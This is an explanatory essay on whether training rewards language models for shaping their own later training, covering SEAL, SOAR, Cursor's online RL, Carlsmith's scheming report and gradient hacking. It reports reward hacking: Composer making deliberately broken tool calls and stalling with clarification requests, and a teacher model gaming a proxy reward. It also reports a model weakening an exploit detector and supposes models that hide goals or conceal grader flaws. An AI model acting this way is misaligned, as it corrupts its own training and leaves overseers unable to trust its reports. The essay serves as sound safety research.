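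The outer loop can't penalise an exploit that its training environments don't contain. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) searched for an intrinsic reward among combinations of four general-purpose drives, without meta-gradients. On a task held out from the search, PPO did better with the reward it found than with the extrinsic reward alone or a novelty bonus. But when the environment offered a reset action that had been absent during the search, learning collapsed and the agents did worse than with the extrinsic reward alone.

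In that failure, an action undermines a reward, but the policy does not write its own training signal. For it to do so, its outputs would have to determine the update directly, and the outer loop would have to credit it for the result, as happens when a language model learns to write self-edits.

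## Can a language model learn to write its own training data?

A learned intrinsic reward shapes a policy's updates from outside, but a language model can shape its own updates more directly because it both produces text and trains on text. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a method called SEAL. The model reads new material, writes a self-edit (training text, training settings or both) and trains using it. An outer loop then reinforces the self-edits that led to good updates.

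### From a self-edit to a reward

Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters and $C$ the new material, such as a passage. SEAL then works as follows:

1. The model reads $C$ and writes a self-edit $e$.
2. Ordinary fine-tuning, following $e$, changes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'$.
3. The updated model takes a test on the same material. If $C$ was a passage, the model has to answer without the passage in its input.
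4. The test result determines the self-edit's reward $r$.
5. The outer loop changes $\theta$ to make successful self-edits more likely.

The last step starts from $\theta$, not $\theta'$. During training, SEAL uses the updated model only for the test and then discards it.

Zweiger and colleagues first tried PPO and GRPO, another policy-gradient method, but found the training unstable. They settled on a simpler procedure that samples several self-edits, keeps the successful ones and fine-tunes the model to write them. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, this approximately follows the policy gradient

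$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(e\mid C)\big]$$

where $p_\theta(e\mid C)$ is the probability that the model writes $e$ after reading $C$. This has the same form as E-MAML's data term, with the self-edit in place of the pre-update data. The exact gradient would have a second term, because $r$ also depends on the parameters from which fine-tuning starts. Zweiger and colleagues omit that term by treating the reward as a fixed number. The original MAML code instead left out the credit for the data. SEAL's outer loop gives credit only to the data, which makes it a fairly direct test of whether a model can learn to supply material for its own parameter update.

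A self-edit that helps one version of the model may not help the next, so Zweiger and colleagues score self-edits only with the current version.

### Learning facts from a passage

The first experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions about them. The prompt asked the model to list implications of a passage, and this list was the self-edit. In each of two rounds, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. Zweiger and colleagues ran the inner loop three times per self-edit to average out noise, kept the best self-edit for each passage, and fine-tuned the model on those 50 self-edits.

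They then tested the model on 200 new passages with 974 questions in total, using GPT-4.1 to compare its answers with the reference answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model trained on one passage at a time and when it trained on all 200 together.

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and self-edits, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
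| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and self-edits, after the outer loop | 47.0 | 43.8 |

The outer loop added 7.3 points in the setting it trained for and 2.8 points with 200 passages. The model learned almost nothing from the passage alone, so most of the benefit came from restating its content in other forms.

A better prompt could raise scores as much as the outer loop did. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the untrained model for a "long list" of implications, it reached 49.3% on single passages, and when they asked it to rewrite the passage in several ways, it reached 49.4%. Both scores beat SEAL's 47.0% with the original prompt. Part of what the outer loop taught the model may therefore have been to write more. In the example they print, the self-edits get longer and more detailed.

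The outer loop still helped with the better prompts. It raised the rewriting prompt's score to 55.6% and the question-and-answer prompt's score from 37.3% to 48.7%. Zweiger and colleagues describe the improvement as roughly 6 to 11 points for every prompt, but their figures show only 2.5 points over two rounds for the "long list" prompt.

### Choosing the settings for abstract puzzles

The second experiment used puzzles from ARC, where the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The model's self-edit was a set of training choices rather than prose: which transformations of the examples to train on (such as rotations and resizing), the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and which parts of the text to count in the loss.

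Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote 15 self-edits for each of 11 training puzzles. The outer loop reinforced a self-edit if the updated model solved the puzzle and the update did not take too much compute. On eight new puzzles, with five self-edits each, 72.5% of the self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before the outer loop. The model solved none of the puzzles from the examples alone.

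That is 29 successes out of 40 instead of 8, on only eight puzzles. Zweiger and colleagues also selected puzzles that the model could solve with good training settings, and one hand-made configuration solved all eight. A model that always wrote that configuration would score 100%. The result therefore shows that the outer loop can find settings that work well for the model's own updates, but not that the model learned to tailor its self-edits to each puzzle.

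### How many updates does the reward cover?

In both experiments, a self-edit's reward depends on a single fine-tuning run. The run contains many gradient steps, but the model writes nothing between them, and the test covers only the material it has just read. If the self-edit also makes the model better or worse at learning from the next passage, the reward doesn't change.

Suppose a model has to learn two passages in turn and can write either of two self-edits for the first. The intensive one brings its score on the first passage to 47% but leaves it able to reach only 40% on the second. The gentle one brings it to 45% on each. SEAL's reward favours the intensive self-edit. If the second update counted with weight $w$, the gentle one would be better whenever

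$$0.45+0.45w>0.47+0.40w,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad w>0.4$$

In SEAL, $w$ is zero, so this reward gives the model no incentive to prepare itself for a second update or to steer a long series of them.

Self-edits do have a lasting effect through the outer loop, which fine-tunes the model to write the winning ones, so the winners of the first round help determine the model that writes self-edits in the second. But Zweiger and colleagues pick the winners before this effect occurs. They also train a single line of models, so there is no population in which selection could favour self-edits with good long-term effects.

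The one-update reward also doesn't penalise forgetting. Zweiger and colleagues gave the model a series of passages, updated it after each one and retested it on all the earlier ones. Over eight updates, its performance on earlier passages gradually declined, though it didn't collapse. They suggest changing the reward to penalise such losses.

Looking further ahead would take much more compute. Scoring one self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, because it required fine-tuning and testing a model. One round of the passage experiment needed 750 inner loops and took about six hours on two H100 processors. If each self-edit were scored over ten successive updates, scoring it would take about ten times as much compute.

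Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, went part of the way with SCoL. The model reads a series of 50 passages and names the layers of its own network that should change for each one. (The training text comes from a separate, frozen model that had gone through SEAL training.) Each change stays in place, so the changed model makes the next choice. The reward at step $t$ is

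$$r_t=u_t-\lambda f_t$$

where $u_t$ measures how well the model has learned the current passage, $f_t$ measures how much it has forgotten of the earlier ones, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

The stated objective is the sum of these rewards over the series, which would credit a choice for its effect on later learning. But the outer loop doesn't train on that sum. At each passage, SCoL tries ten choices, keeps the one with the highest $r_t$, and trains the original model to prefer choices with higher $r_t$ over those with lower. The penalty makes $r_t$ account for effects on earlier passages, but not on later ones. The model would therefore get no credit for leaving some layers untouched to benefit later passages, even if doing so raised the total.

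*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a 2026 preprint, describes a method with no outer loop. It reports that a model with 27 billion parameters diagnosed its own failures and edited the responsible weights directly, without gradients or training. One edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 points on 490 problems it had never seen. If this holds up, a model can have the ability to change itself usefully without any training that rewarded it for doing so. Whether training rewards such edits would then matter less, and what the model is trying to achieve when it makes them would matter more.

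### A teacher rewarded for a student's progress

Outer loops that cover many updates do exist for separate teachers. In *Learning to Teach* (2018), a teacher model selects training data for a student, and one episode of the teacher's training lasts until the student stops improving. An early choice can then earn credit for a result many updates later. *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) rewards the teacher for learning progress, the change in the student's performance $m$ from one update to the next:

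$$m(\theta')-m(\theta)$$

Without discounting, these differences sum to the student's final performance minus its initial performance, as in MAGE. A teacher rewarded for the whole sum would lose no reward if the student's performance dropped temporarily and then fully recovered.

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, applied measured progress to language models, but over a much shorter period. Their method, SOAR, starts with two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a teacher and a student, and a set of maths problems, each of which the model failed to solve in 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning has almost nothing to reinforce on such problems, so the teacher writes easier ones, with answers, for the student to practise on first.

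At each outer step, the teacher writes four sets of 64 problems. For each set, four students train separately for 10 reinforcement-learning steps and then attempt a sample of the hard problems. The set's reward is their average gain in accuracy over a baseline student that has not trained on the set. If the average reward over the last three outer steps exceeds 1 percentage point, a student trained on the best set becomes the new baseline. Otherwise, the students revert to the current baseline.

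These promotions let progress accumulate, but the teacher's reward for each set still depends only on what the set achieves within its own short inner loop. If a set makes the student easier to teach after the next promotion, the teacher gets no reward for that benefit.

To evaluate the method, Sundaram and colleagues trained new students on the hard problems together with the problem sets that had led to promotions, then tested these students on other hard problems. The table gives the percentage of these test problems that students solved at least once in 32 attempts. MATH and HARP are collections of competition problems.

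| Training problems | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems only | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| Hard problems and problems from a teacher with a proxy reward | 14.1 | 9.6 |
| Hard problems and SOAR's problems | 18.9 | 12.3 |
| Hard problems and the full MATH training set | 22.0 | 16.2 |

Sampling four times as many attempts per hard problem during training raised the first MATH figure only to 12.4%, so extra computation of that kind doesn't explain the gain. SOAR's problems also helped on OlympiadBench, a third collection that played no part in the teacher's reward. Even with the short inner loop, each SOAR run occupied 32 processors for 48 to 60 hours.

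SOAR trains a teacher to produce data that improve another copy of the model. The teacher's own parameters change only through the outer loop, and it got no better at solving the hard problems itself. SOAR is therefore closer to opponent shaping in a cooperative setting than to a model influencing its own updates.

### A reflector that writes prompts for later tasks

Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026), in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, kept the acting model's parameters fixed and changed only its instructions. The actor attempts a small batch of tasks. A second model, the reflector, reads the record of those attempts and writes a new prompt for the actor, which then attempts a new batch. The prompt has to help with tasks the actor hasn't seen, whereas LaMer's reflections help with another attempt at the same puzzle. Both models were copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the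 outer loop trained only the reflector.

The training reward measures that goal only indirectly, by letting the actor try the *previous* batch again with the new prompt. Shalev and colleagues reason that working out what would have gone better last time is a useful step towards doing better next time. Each prompt also determines what experience the actor collects next, and so what the reflector will have to learn from. But the reward covers only one change of prompt, so a prompt that made the actor explore would not be rewarded for the later benefit.

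The reflector was trained on some kinds of task and tested on others. Over ten turns with batches of three tasks, the actor using its best prompt solved 49.2% of "cool an object and place it" tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 42.4% with an untrained reflector and 13.3% with the initial prompt. On tasks that involve finding and placing two objects, the corresponding figures were 42.5%, 34.6% and 27.7%. The trained reflector also did better on most tasks in MiniHack, a set of small grid games.

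Shalev and colleagues chose the best of ten prompts using the same tasks on which they reported its score, which inflates the gain over the initial prompt. On the two-object tasks, the initial prompt's score had a standard deviation of 6.5 points between runs. With that much variation, the best of ten independent scores would be about 10 points above their average even if all ten prompts were equally good. The untrained reflector's gain of 6.9 points could therefore come entirely from this selection. The trained reflector's gain of 14.8 points is harder to explain that way. Its lead over the untrained reflector is better evidence, because both scores are the best of ten.

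Transfer to a different benchmark depended on the batch size. A reflector trained on MiniHack with batches of five did better than an untrained one on four of six ALFWorld task types. With batches of three, it did worse on all six.

### Higher scores without the intended learning

The clearest case of a misleading score comes from the proxy-reward teacher in the SOAR experiments. Its reward was high for problems that the student solved occasionally and zero for problems that it never solved. If $s$ is the student's success rate, each problem earns

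$$1-s\ \text{ if } s>0,\qquad 0\ \text{ if } s=0$$

This reward is supposed to identify problems at the right level of difficulty, but it doesn't measure whether the student learns anything from them. Since the teacher also writes the answers, it would earn almost the maximum reward for a problem with a wrong answer if the student gave that same answer once in 32 attempts.

Sundaram and colleagues don't report that trick, but they did find that the proxy-reward teacher's problems became much less varied, with a diversity score of 10.8 compared with 34.9 for the untrained model. They take this as evidence of reward hacking. One of three such teachers produced problems from which students learned little or nothing useful for the hard problems. The researchers detected the failure by training new students on each teacher's problems and testing them on real ones. Checking the teacher's answers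 would have been misleading, since 55% of the proxy-reward teacher's problems had fully correct solutions, compared with 32.8% of those that led to promotions in SOAR.

SOAR's own reward is harder to exploit because it measures accuracy on real problems that the teacher never sees. Practice on mostly wrong answers might damage the student's other abilities, but the reward would reflect that damage only if it also lowered accuracy on the hard problems. The reward is also coarse. One extra success among 64 sampled problems raises a single student's accuracy by 1.6 points, which is more than the threshold for promotion. Averaging over several students reduces this noise.

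A teacher that does see the test problem can raise the score more easily by giving away the answer. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) compared language models as maths tutors, measuring student success and leaked solutions separately. The general-purpose models with the largest gains in student success also revealed solutions often. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trained tutors on a reward for learning gains and found that whether the reward favours teaching or giving the answer depends on how learning is measured.

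SEAL's model can't leak the test in this way, because it writes its self-edit before it sees the questions. It could still learn to predict what SQuAD questions are usually about and neglect the rest of the passage. This could explain the large gain with the question-and-answer prompt, but so could self-edits that are better in general. Testing on new passages with the same kind of question can't distinguish these explanations. A better test would include questions that require inferences SQuAD rarely does, and would measure unrelated knowledge before and after the update.

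The main risk is that the reflector writes a prompt containing hints about the replayed batch, such as where a particular object was. Shalev and colleagues instruct it to write for future tasks, and their tests on new tasks would expose a reflector that wrote only such hints. They also test on new *kinds* of task, which rules out a reflector that had memorised one good prompt for each kind it trained on. SEAL's puzzle experiment lacks this safeguard.

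Zweiger and colleagues propose that a future version of SEAL could write its own test questions, which would let it train on passages that have none. The model would then control both its training text and its test, so it could raise its reward by asking easy questions or questions that its self-edit already answers. Checking whether it had learned the passage would require questions from another source.

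## Does the ordinary training of language models reward effects on later training?

SEAL's outer loop scores a self-edit by what the model can do after an update. Most training of language models doesn't take even that one update into account when scoring an output. In the dominant recipe for coding agents, as *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes it, the model works in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) until tests or graders certify the result, and that result supplies the reward for updating the policy. The reward doesn't depend on what the model will learn from the attempt.

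During pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict existing text, the model has even less opportunity to influence its later training, because its predictions don't change the text it is trained on next.

### The term that the standard gradient leaves out

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give the formula behind one commercial system. Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor, suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept or ignore. If $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ the suggestion and $R$ the reward, the training follows

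$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of states the model encounters, and it contains no $\theta$. In practice it might depend on $\theta$, since suggestions change people's code and perhaps their habits. The full gradient would then have another term:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(s)\big]$$

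This is related to E-MAML's data term, and Tab's training doesn't include it. Including it would be hard because nobody knows how a small change in the model's parameters would affect users' code.

As an illustration, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain use a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. A suggestion with acceptance probability $p$ then has an expected reward of $p-0.25$. Suppose a suggestion has a 20% chance of being accepted, so showing it loses 0.05 on average, but seeing it would nudge the programmer towards a more predictable style and add 0.1 to tomorrow's reward. A return that gave tomorrow's reward a weight $w$ would favour showing the suggestion whenever $w$ was above 0.5. The formula omits tomorrow's reward, which is equivalent to setting $w$ to zero, so training makes the suggestion less likely.

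Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether models might behave well in training for strategic reasons, discusses a starker version of this trade-off. Each day an agent can take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. His understanding, partly from Krueger and colleagues' experiments, is that simple policy gradients learn to take the point. He says he is somewhat confused about why, because an agent that starts the day with 10 points from yesterday will do better than expected whatever it does, so training might reinforce the policy of giving that produced those points.

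For a plain policy gradient, this effect cancels on average. Suppose that the agent gives half the time and expects 5.5 points. On a good day, giving leaves it with 10 points and taking leaves it with 11, which are 4.5 and 5.5 above expectation. Both actions gain, but taking gains more. The average push on the log-odds of giving is

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\,(4.5-5.5)=-0.25$$

On a bad day the agent ends with 0 or 1, both below the expected 5.5, and the push is again $\tfrac14(-5.5+4.5) = -0.25$. The good start does not affect the push because the agent has it before choosing.

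The two pushes cancel only if the actions come from the policy being updated. If training reuses actions from an older policy without correcting for the difference, the pushes are wrongly weighted and a lucky start can distort the result. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain deploy each new version to users before computing the next update, but their reason is the more ordinary one that their gradient estimate is unbiased only with fresh data.

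### The incentivized episode

People usually use "episode" to mean a natural-looking unit, such as one game of chess or one conversation with a chatbot. Carlsmith calls this the intuitive episode and distinguishes it from the incentivized episode, the period whose outcomes training directly pressures a model to optimize. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, because no update can respond to anything that happens after training ends. It can be much shorter, and is one day for the agent in the points example.

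Conversely, if one counts the prediction of a single word as an episode, training can reward a language model for calculations that help in later episodes. A transformer, the usual architecture of these models, reuses its internal calculations at one position when it predicts later positions. The gradient from a later error therefore reaches the earlier calculation, and training rewards the model for computing things early that will be useful later. In pretraining this affects only the model's internal calculations, not the words that follow, which are already fixed.

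An episode can also be very long without spanning a parameter update. According to *Train What You Deploy*, one response from a production coding agent can span many calls to the model and hundreds of thousands of tokens. Training can reward a model for spending the first hour of such a task reading documentation, because the reward at the end covers the whole task. Longer tasks can therefore reward planning further ahead, but on their own they don't reward effects on the next parameter update.

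### What could add the missing credit

Training can favour a behaviour because of its effect on later training only if two requirements are met. The behaviour must be able to change the conditions of later training (a channel), and the results of that change must help determine which behaviours persist (credit). Several common practices meet one of these requirements.

Multi-episode training, as in LaMer, MAGE and RL²F, explicitly credits earlier attempts for their effects on later ones. These are published research methods, and the papers don't show that any developer trained a released product this way. An earlier attempt can also affect a later one only through text in the model's input.

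Selection among runs or checkpoints can reward effects on later training even if every gradient update is myopic. Carlsmith imagines 1,000 agents that each play 100 games, with ordinary updates along the way. The developer then keeps the agent that did best in the last game. An agent that had sacrificed early games to become better at the last one would have an advantage. Population-based training had this kind of effect in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Xu and colleagues have used such an outer loop on language models, but only with fixed validation problems.

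Choosing among checkpoints is a documented part of Cursor's online training, described below, but it is a crude form of selection. One choice among 1,000 agents carries at most about ten bits of information, and a pass-or-fail test at most one, whereas a single gradient step adjusts every trainable parameter. Carlsmith expects outer loops of this kind to exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent, although this depends on the details. Still, as with long copying intervals, weak selection may be enough for behaviour that loses no immediate reward.

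Hyperparameter search, which Zheng and colleagues used for their learned rewards, is an even weaker source of credit, because it selects settings and doesn't copy networks. Carlsmith extends the point to research as a whole, where people try many learning algorithms and keep those that work, but he thinks this selection is generally too weak to matter for his question. Developers select more directly when they notice an unwanted behaviour, change the reward and train again, though this removes only the behaviour they can see.

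When training episodes share an environment, one episode can affect another, but it isn't rewarded for those effects. Suppose several copies of a model work on the same codebase, each with its own reward. One copy can leave a helpful note or a broken file for the next, but the consequences count towards the next copy's reward. To credit the first copy, the developer would have to reward the group as a whole. If every episode starts from a fresh sandbox, one episode can't affect another through the environment at all. Collaborative coding is an obvious candidate for shared training environments in future, though standard training with verifiable rewards doesn't require them.

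### Learning from users every few hours

Online learning from users gives a model the most opportunity to affect its later training, and it is already in commercial use. Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and in September 2025 it took 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy a new version and collect the data for the next training step. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain called this approach unusual, writing that most other providers train on static datasets or pay people to label data, and release a new model only every few months.

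By March 2026 Cursor was doing something similar with Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current checkpoint, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the weights. It then evaluates the new checkpoint and deploys it if nothing has got significantly worse.

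Most interactions are short, so Composer gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Most of the consequences that count towards its reward therefore arrive before the next checkpoint, and the incentivized episode seems to end before the next update takes effect. But Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for longer in the background, with users checking in every few hours or less often. If a task outlasted a training cycle and the service switched checkpoints during it, the reward for an early step would depend partly on work done by the updated model. Ordinary training would then assign some credit across an update without anyone deliberately adding an outer loop.

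Composer has already affected its own training data in a less far-sighted way. To do its work it has to call tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor at first discarded any example in which the call was invalid. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, so that those tasks never produced a negative reward. Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but the simplest policy gradient would produce them without any foresight. Let $b$ be the probability of a broken call on some task and $v$ the average reward of a valid attempt. Discarded examples contribute nothing, so the average push on the log-odds of a broken call comes entirely from the valid ones:

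$$-\,b(1-b)\,v$$

If the model usually succeeds, $v$ is positive and broken calls become rarer. If it usually fails, $v$ is negative and they become more common, simply because every alternative loses probability.

This looks like a case of training rewarding a model for affecting its later training, since the deployed model changed which of its experiences would enter its next update. But the return that trained it did not include any later update. Avoiding an immediate penalty was enough to produce the behavior, and the change in the data was a side effect. That change probably made later updates worse, since they lacked the failures. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

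Composer also learned to exploit its reward by asking users for clarification. Part of the reward came from the edits it made, and asking let it put off risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of interactions with an edit fell until the team noticed and changed the reward. Unlike the questions in Cook and colleagues' experiments, these questions protected Composer's reward whether or not the answers were useful, so a rise in question-asking is poor evidence that a model is investing in later knowledge.

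Cursor also compares versions of Composer by A/B test, in which different groups of users get different versions. The tests of Composer 1.5 found a 2.28% increase in edits that stayed in the codebase and a 3.13% decrease in dissatisfied follow-up messages. Suppose that one version gradually leads its users to ask for easier things. They would send fewer dissatisfied messages, and a long enough test would favour that version, even though no gradient had rewarded the change in the users. A test of a few hours would mostly miss this effect. Jackson and colleagues report nothing of the kind, and an ordinary improvement in the model would explain their figures. But A/B testing is the part of this documented commercial process where the selection effect from Krueger and colleagues' experiments could most plausibly arise.

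### Is the incentivized episode a confused idea?

Carlsmith acknowledges that a short incentivized episode doesn't guarantee a model with short-term goals. A model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes could acquire the goal of having as many gold coins as possible, ever, since that goal and the short-term one might call for exactly the same actions during those ten minutes. But he claims that the gradients, "by definition", don't directly pressure the model to have the longer-term goal, and that they will punish it to the extent that it leads the model to sacrifice reward within the episode.

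A commenter on the online version of that section objected that no such claim can be true by definition. We know in advance only which events cause the updates, and which goals the updates produce is an empirical question. The commenter imagined developers who have superb tools for reading a model's internal states and who reward whatever patterns amount to caring about the distant future. Every update would respond to something happening now, but the commenter thought it would be absurd to say that training put no direct pressure on the model to care about the future. The commenter suggested the term "*incentivizing* episode", since the episode provides the incentive.

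The same point holds in less exotic cases. Training can push models towards long-term goals even if high reward within the episode doesn't require such goals, as long as it makes them more likely. If models that care about the distant future happen to be better at ten-minute tasks, rewarding success on those tasks will tend to produce such models.

Carlsmith anticipates part of this. He describes a company that wants long-term profit and rewards its model, in the short term, for decisions that seem likely to produce it. If the overseers judge well enough, the policy with the highest reward may be one that aims at long-term profit. He grants that it is natural to say that training "directly pressures" the model towards this goal, but he still calls the goal "beyond-episode" because the profits haven't occurred when the model is updated. He also excludes cases where a good forecaster supplies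 the reward, so that the update reflects future consequences. His definition counts only consequences that have already occurred and then influenced a gradient.

The two sides agree about the mechanism, and the objection is right about the wording. The causal definition lets us check, by tracing what enters the reward, whether an action gets credit for its effect on a later update, but we can't use it to predict the trained model's goals. The commenter acknowledged that the practical implications might be slight if the correction only changes "this can't happen" to "this is rare". We would have to measure how rare it is.

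### Models that want reward beyond the episode

A model that came to seek reward for its own sake might seek it only in the present episode, or for every copy that shares its weights. One 2026 argument is that training will often work against the broader goal, but only if episodes interact.

One of its examples is confession training, in which a model completes a task and then, in a separate episode, earns reward for an honest account of how it did so. A model whose goal is reward in the present episode alone will confess if it exploited a flaw in the grader. A model whose goal includes reward for later copies may stay silent so that nobody repairs the flaw. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an honest confession earns 1, silence earns 0, and the unrepaired flaw is worth 0.3 in each of the next five episodes. Silence then earns 1.5 in total, and confession earns 1. Ordinary training uses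 only the reward from the confession episode, so it pushes towards confessing.

Shared coding projects would have a similar effect if each copy had its own reward, because a model that neglected its subtask to help the other copies would score lower. A model would also score lower if it tried to make future episodes easier by tampering with the environment or leaving hints, because even successful attempts use up steps in the current episode, and a monitor might penalise them.

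If episodes are isolated from each other, a model with the broader goal has few chances to act on it. The goal therefore doesn't lower the model's reward, so training may not remove it.

Pretraining could supply such a goal, because most text refers to an AI model as a single thing with a name, not as thousands of separate conversations. Some developers also train a consistent character across all copies. The evidence is thin. In one transcript, a model quietly weakened a detector for reward exploits, although nobody would use the detector on that episode. But researchers had trained that model to exploit its rewards, so the transcript shows little about what ordinary training produces.

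Penalising the broader goal doesn't necessarily remove it either. Training might narrow the goal to the present episode, which could be a small change, since the two goals differ only in the time they cover. Or it might produce a model that refrains from acting on the broader goal during training so that the goal survives. The argument's proponents give tentative personal estimates for near-future models that seek reward: 55% that the model cares only about the present episode, 25% that it has the broader goal and hides it, and 20% that it has the broader goal and doesn't hide it.

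### Gradient descent as its own outer loop

So far, something has had to be added to gradient descent to give credit for effects on later training. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) found in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that plain gradient descent can also change how a model learns from later data.

They took Pythia, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and a set of 4,000 famous people with six questions about each. They replaced most of the names with meaningless aliases. A definition might state that "xyz" is Cleopatra, and a separate training example might ask what xyz did, with the answer "Queen". Every definition began with one of two tags, each a random string of six characters. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data, while those with the other never did. For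 example, a definition with the unreliable tag might say that "abc" is Socrates, while the answers about abc fitted someone else. Since the tags were random strings, the model could learn which was reliable only from training.

The second stage introduced new people and new aliases, and contained only definitions. It had no questions about the new aliases, so nothing in it rewarded the model for believing one tag more than the other. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered as if it believed the definitions with the reliable tag more than those with the unreliable one. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs with fresh aliases and tags. The model's training loss was practically the same for both kinds of definition, so it had learned them equally well as text but relied more on those with the reliable tag when answering questions.

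The gap was larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. In that test, definitions with a brand-new tag did better than those with the reliable one, and the researchers can't explain why.

Other variants ruled out some easy explanations:

- When the tags carried no information about reliability, the difference between them disappeared. When they were right 95% of the time, the model went more by the tag than by whether a particular definition agreed with the answers.
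- The effect became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. It also appeared, weakly, in a small model trained from scratch on number puzzles, and in an image classifier.
- It depended on word order. The model had to read the person's name last.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare the result to MAML, except that their model reached a good starting point for later updates without a meta-gradient. Their leading explanation is gradient alignment, and a short calculation shows how it could work. Take two batches of data with losses $L_1$ and $L_2$, gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, and step size $\alpha$. A step on the first batch changes the loss on the second by about

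$$L_2(\theta-\alpha g_1)-L_2(\theta)\approx-\alpha\,g_1^{\top}g_2$$

so learning from one batch helps with the other when the gradients point the same way. Now take a step on each batch in turn. The second step starts from slightly different parameters, and averaging over both possible orders gives a total change of

$$-\alpha(g_1+g_2)+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\big(g_1^{\top}g_2\big)$$

The first part is ordinary learning. The last part moves the parameters to where the two gradients agree more, so that an update on one batch reduces the loss more on the other. Alex Nichol and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that MAML also relies on terms of this kind. Ordinary training thus contains a meta-gradient at every pair of steps, though it is of order $\alpha^2$ and so normally small.

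Aligning a definition with its questions suits the training data only when the definition is reliable. This difference could carry over to new definitions through the tag. To check, the researchers measured gradients on the second-stage examples before the model had trained on any of them, and found that definitions with the reliable tag were better aligned with their questions. The effect also weakened with larger batches, as the explanation predicts, and nearly disappeared when each step used almost the whole dataset. But large batches made the model worse at everything, so the batch-size result is hard to interpret.

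The difference might instead arise during recall, if the model stores the two kinds of definition in different places and learns to retrieve only from the reliable one. If it did this by identifying which tag an alias had come with, the tag should be detectable in its internal activations while it answers. A simple classifier trained on those activations couldn't detect the tag in the standard set-up, even though the effect was present. This result doesn't rule out the possibility that the model never retrieves from the unreliable place, whatever the tag.

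Or perhaps the model had learned to read the tags as "is" and "is not", and so was reading the later definitions correctly. Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this interpretation helpful but don't consider it an explanation, because neither stage's loss required the model to apply those meanings to aliases that had no questions in training. When they trained only on second-stage definitions, with the words "is" and "is not" as tags, the "is" statements had more effect than the "is not" statements on answers to questions about names, but not on answers about facts such as a person's country. In a 2024 summary of the work, Krasheninnikov lists how to distinguish implicit meta-learning from "mundane" generalisation as an open question.

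The experiment concerns how strongly later text changes a model, not how the model acts. The model chose none of its data, and training didn't reward any behaviour for its effect on an update. If gradient alignment is the right explanation, the weak outer loop in ordinary training favours parameters that learn well from data similar to what the model has already seen, which is quite different from favouring actions that influence later training. The experiment also used only artificial datasets, so it isn't known how much of this happens when a model trains on real documents.

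An explicit outer loop can also favor networks that resist later training. In *Meta learning to gradient hack*, Pope (2021) found a network that later training barely changed, though the experiment used supervised regression and worked only for a constant function.

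## Can the incentive to influence later training be removed?

To remove the incentive to influence later training, a developer must ensure that a behaviour's effects on that training do not help the behaviour persist. In 2020, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which lets learners change their environment but gives the benefit of each change to a different learner.

### Moving learners between copies of an environment

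Context swapping trains $N$ learners in $N$ copies of the same environment. With three learners, it works like this:

1. Learner A starts in copy 1, B in copy 2 and C in copy 3. Each learner makes an observation, acts and receives its reward.
2. Every learner moves on to the next copy, and the one in the last copy moves to the first. A now acts in the state that B left behind, B in the state that C left and C in the state that A left.
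3. The learners keep acting and moving until the interval of $T$ steps is over. The outer loop then scores them and copies the better ones over the worse ones, as usual.

If $N$ is larger than $T$, no learner acts twice in the same copy before the outer loop scores it. With three learners and an interval of six steps, each learner would visit every copy twice, so a lasting change it made on the first visit could raise its reward on the second.

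In the game against one's own last move, swapping makes a learner play against another learner's last move instead. Its expected reward is still $c-\tfrac12p-\tfrac12$, where $p$ is its probability of cooperating and $c$ is 1 if that last move was to cooperate and 0 otherwise. But because another learner made that move, raising $p$ no longer raises the average of $c$ and only lowers the learner's own reward. Krueger and colleagues add that a cooperator also raises the next learner's score, so the cooperator does worse by comparison when the outer loop selects which learners to copy.

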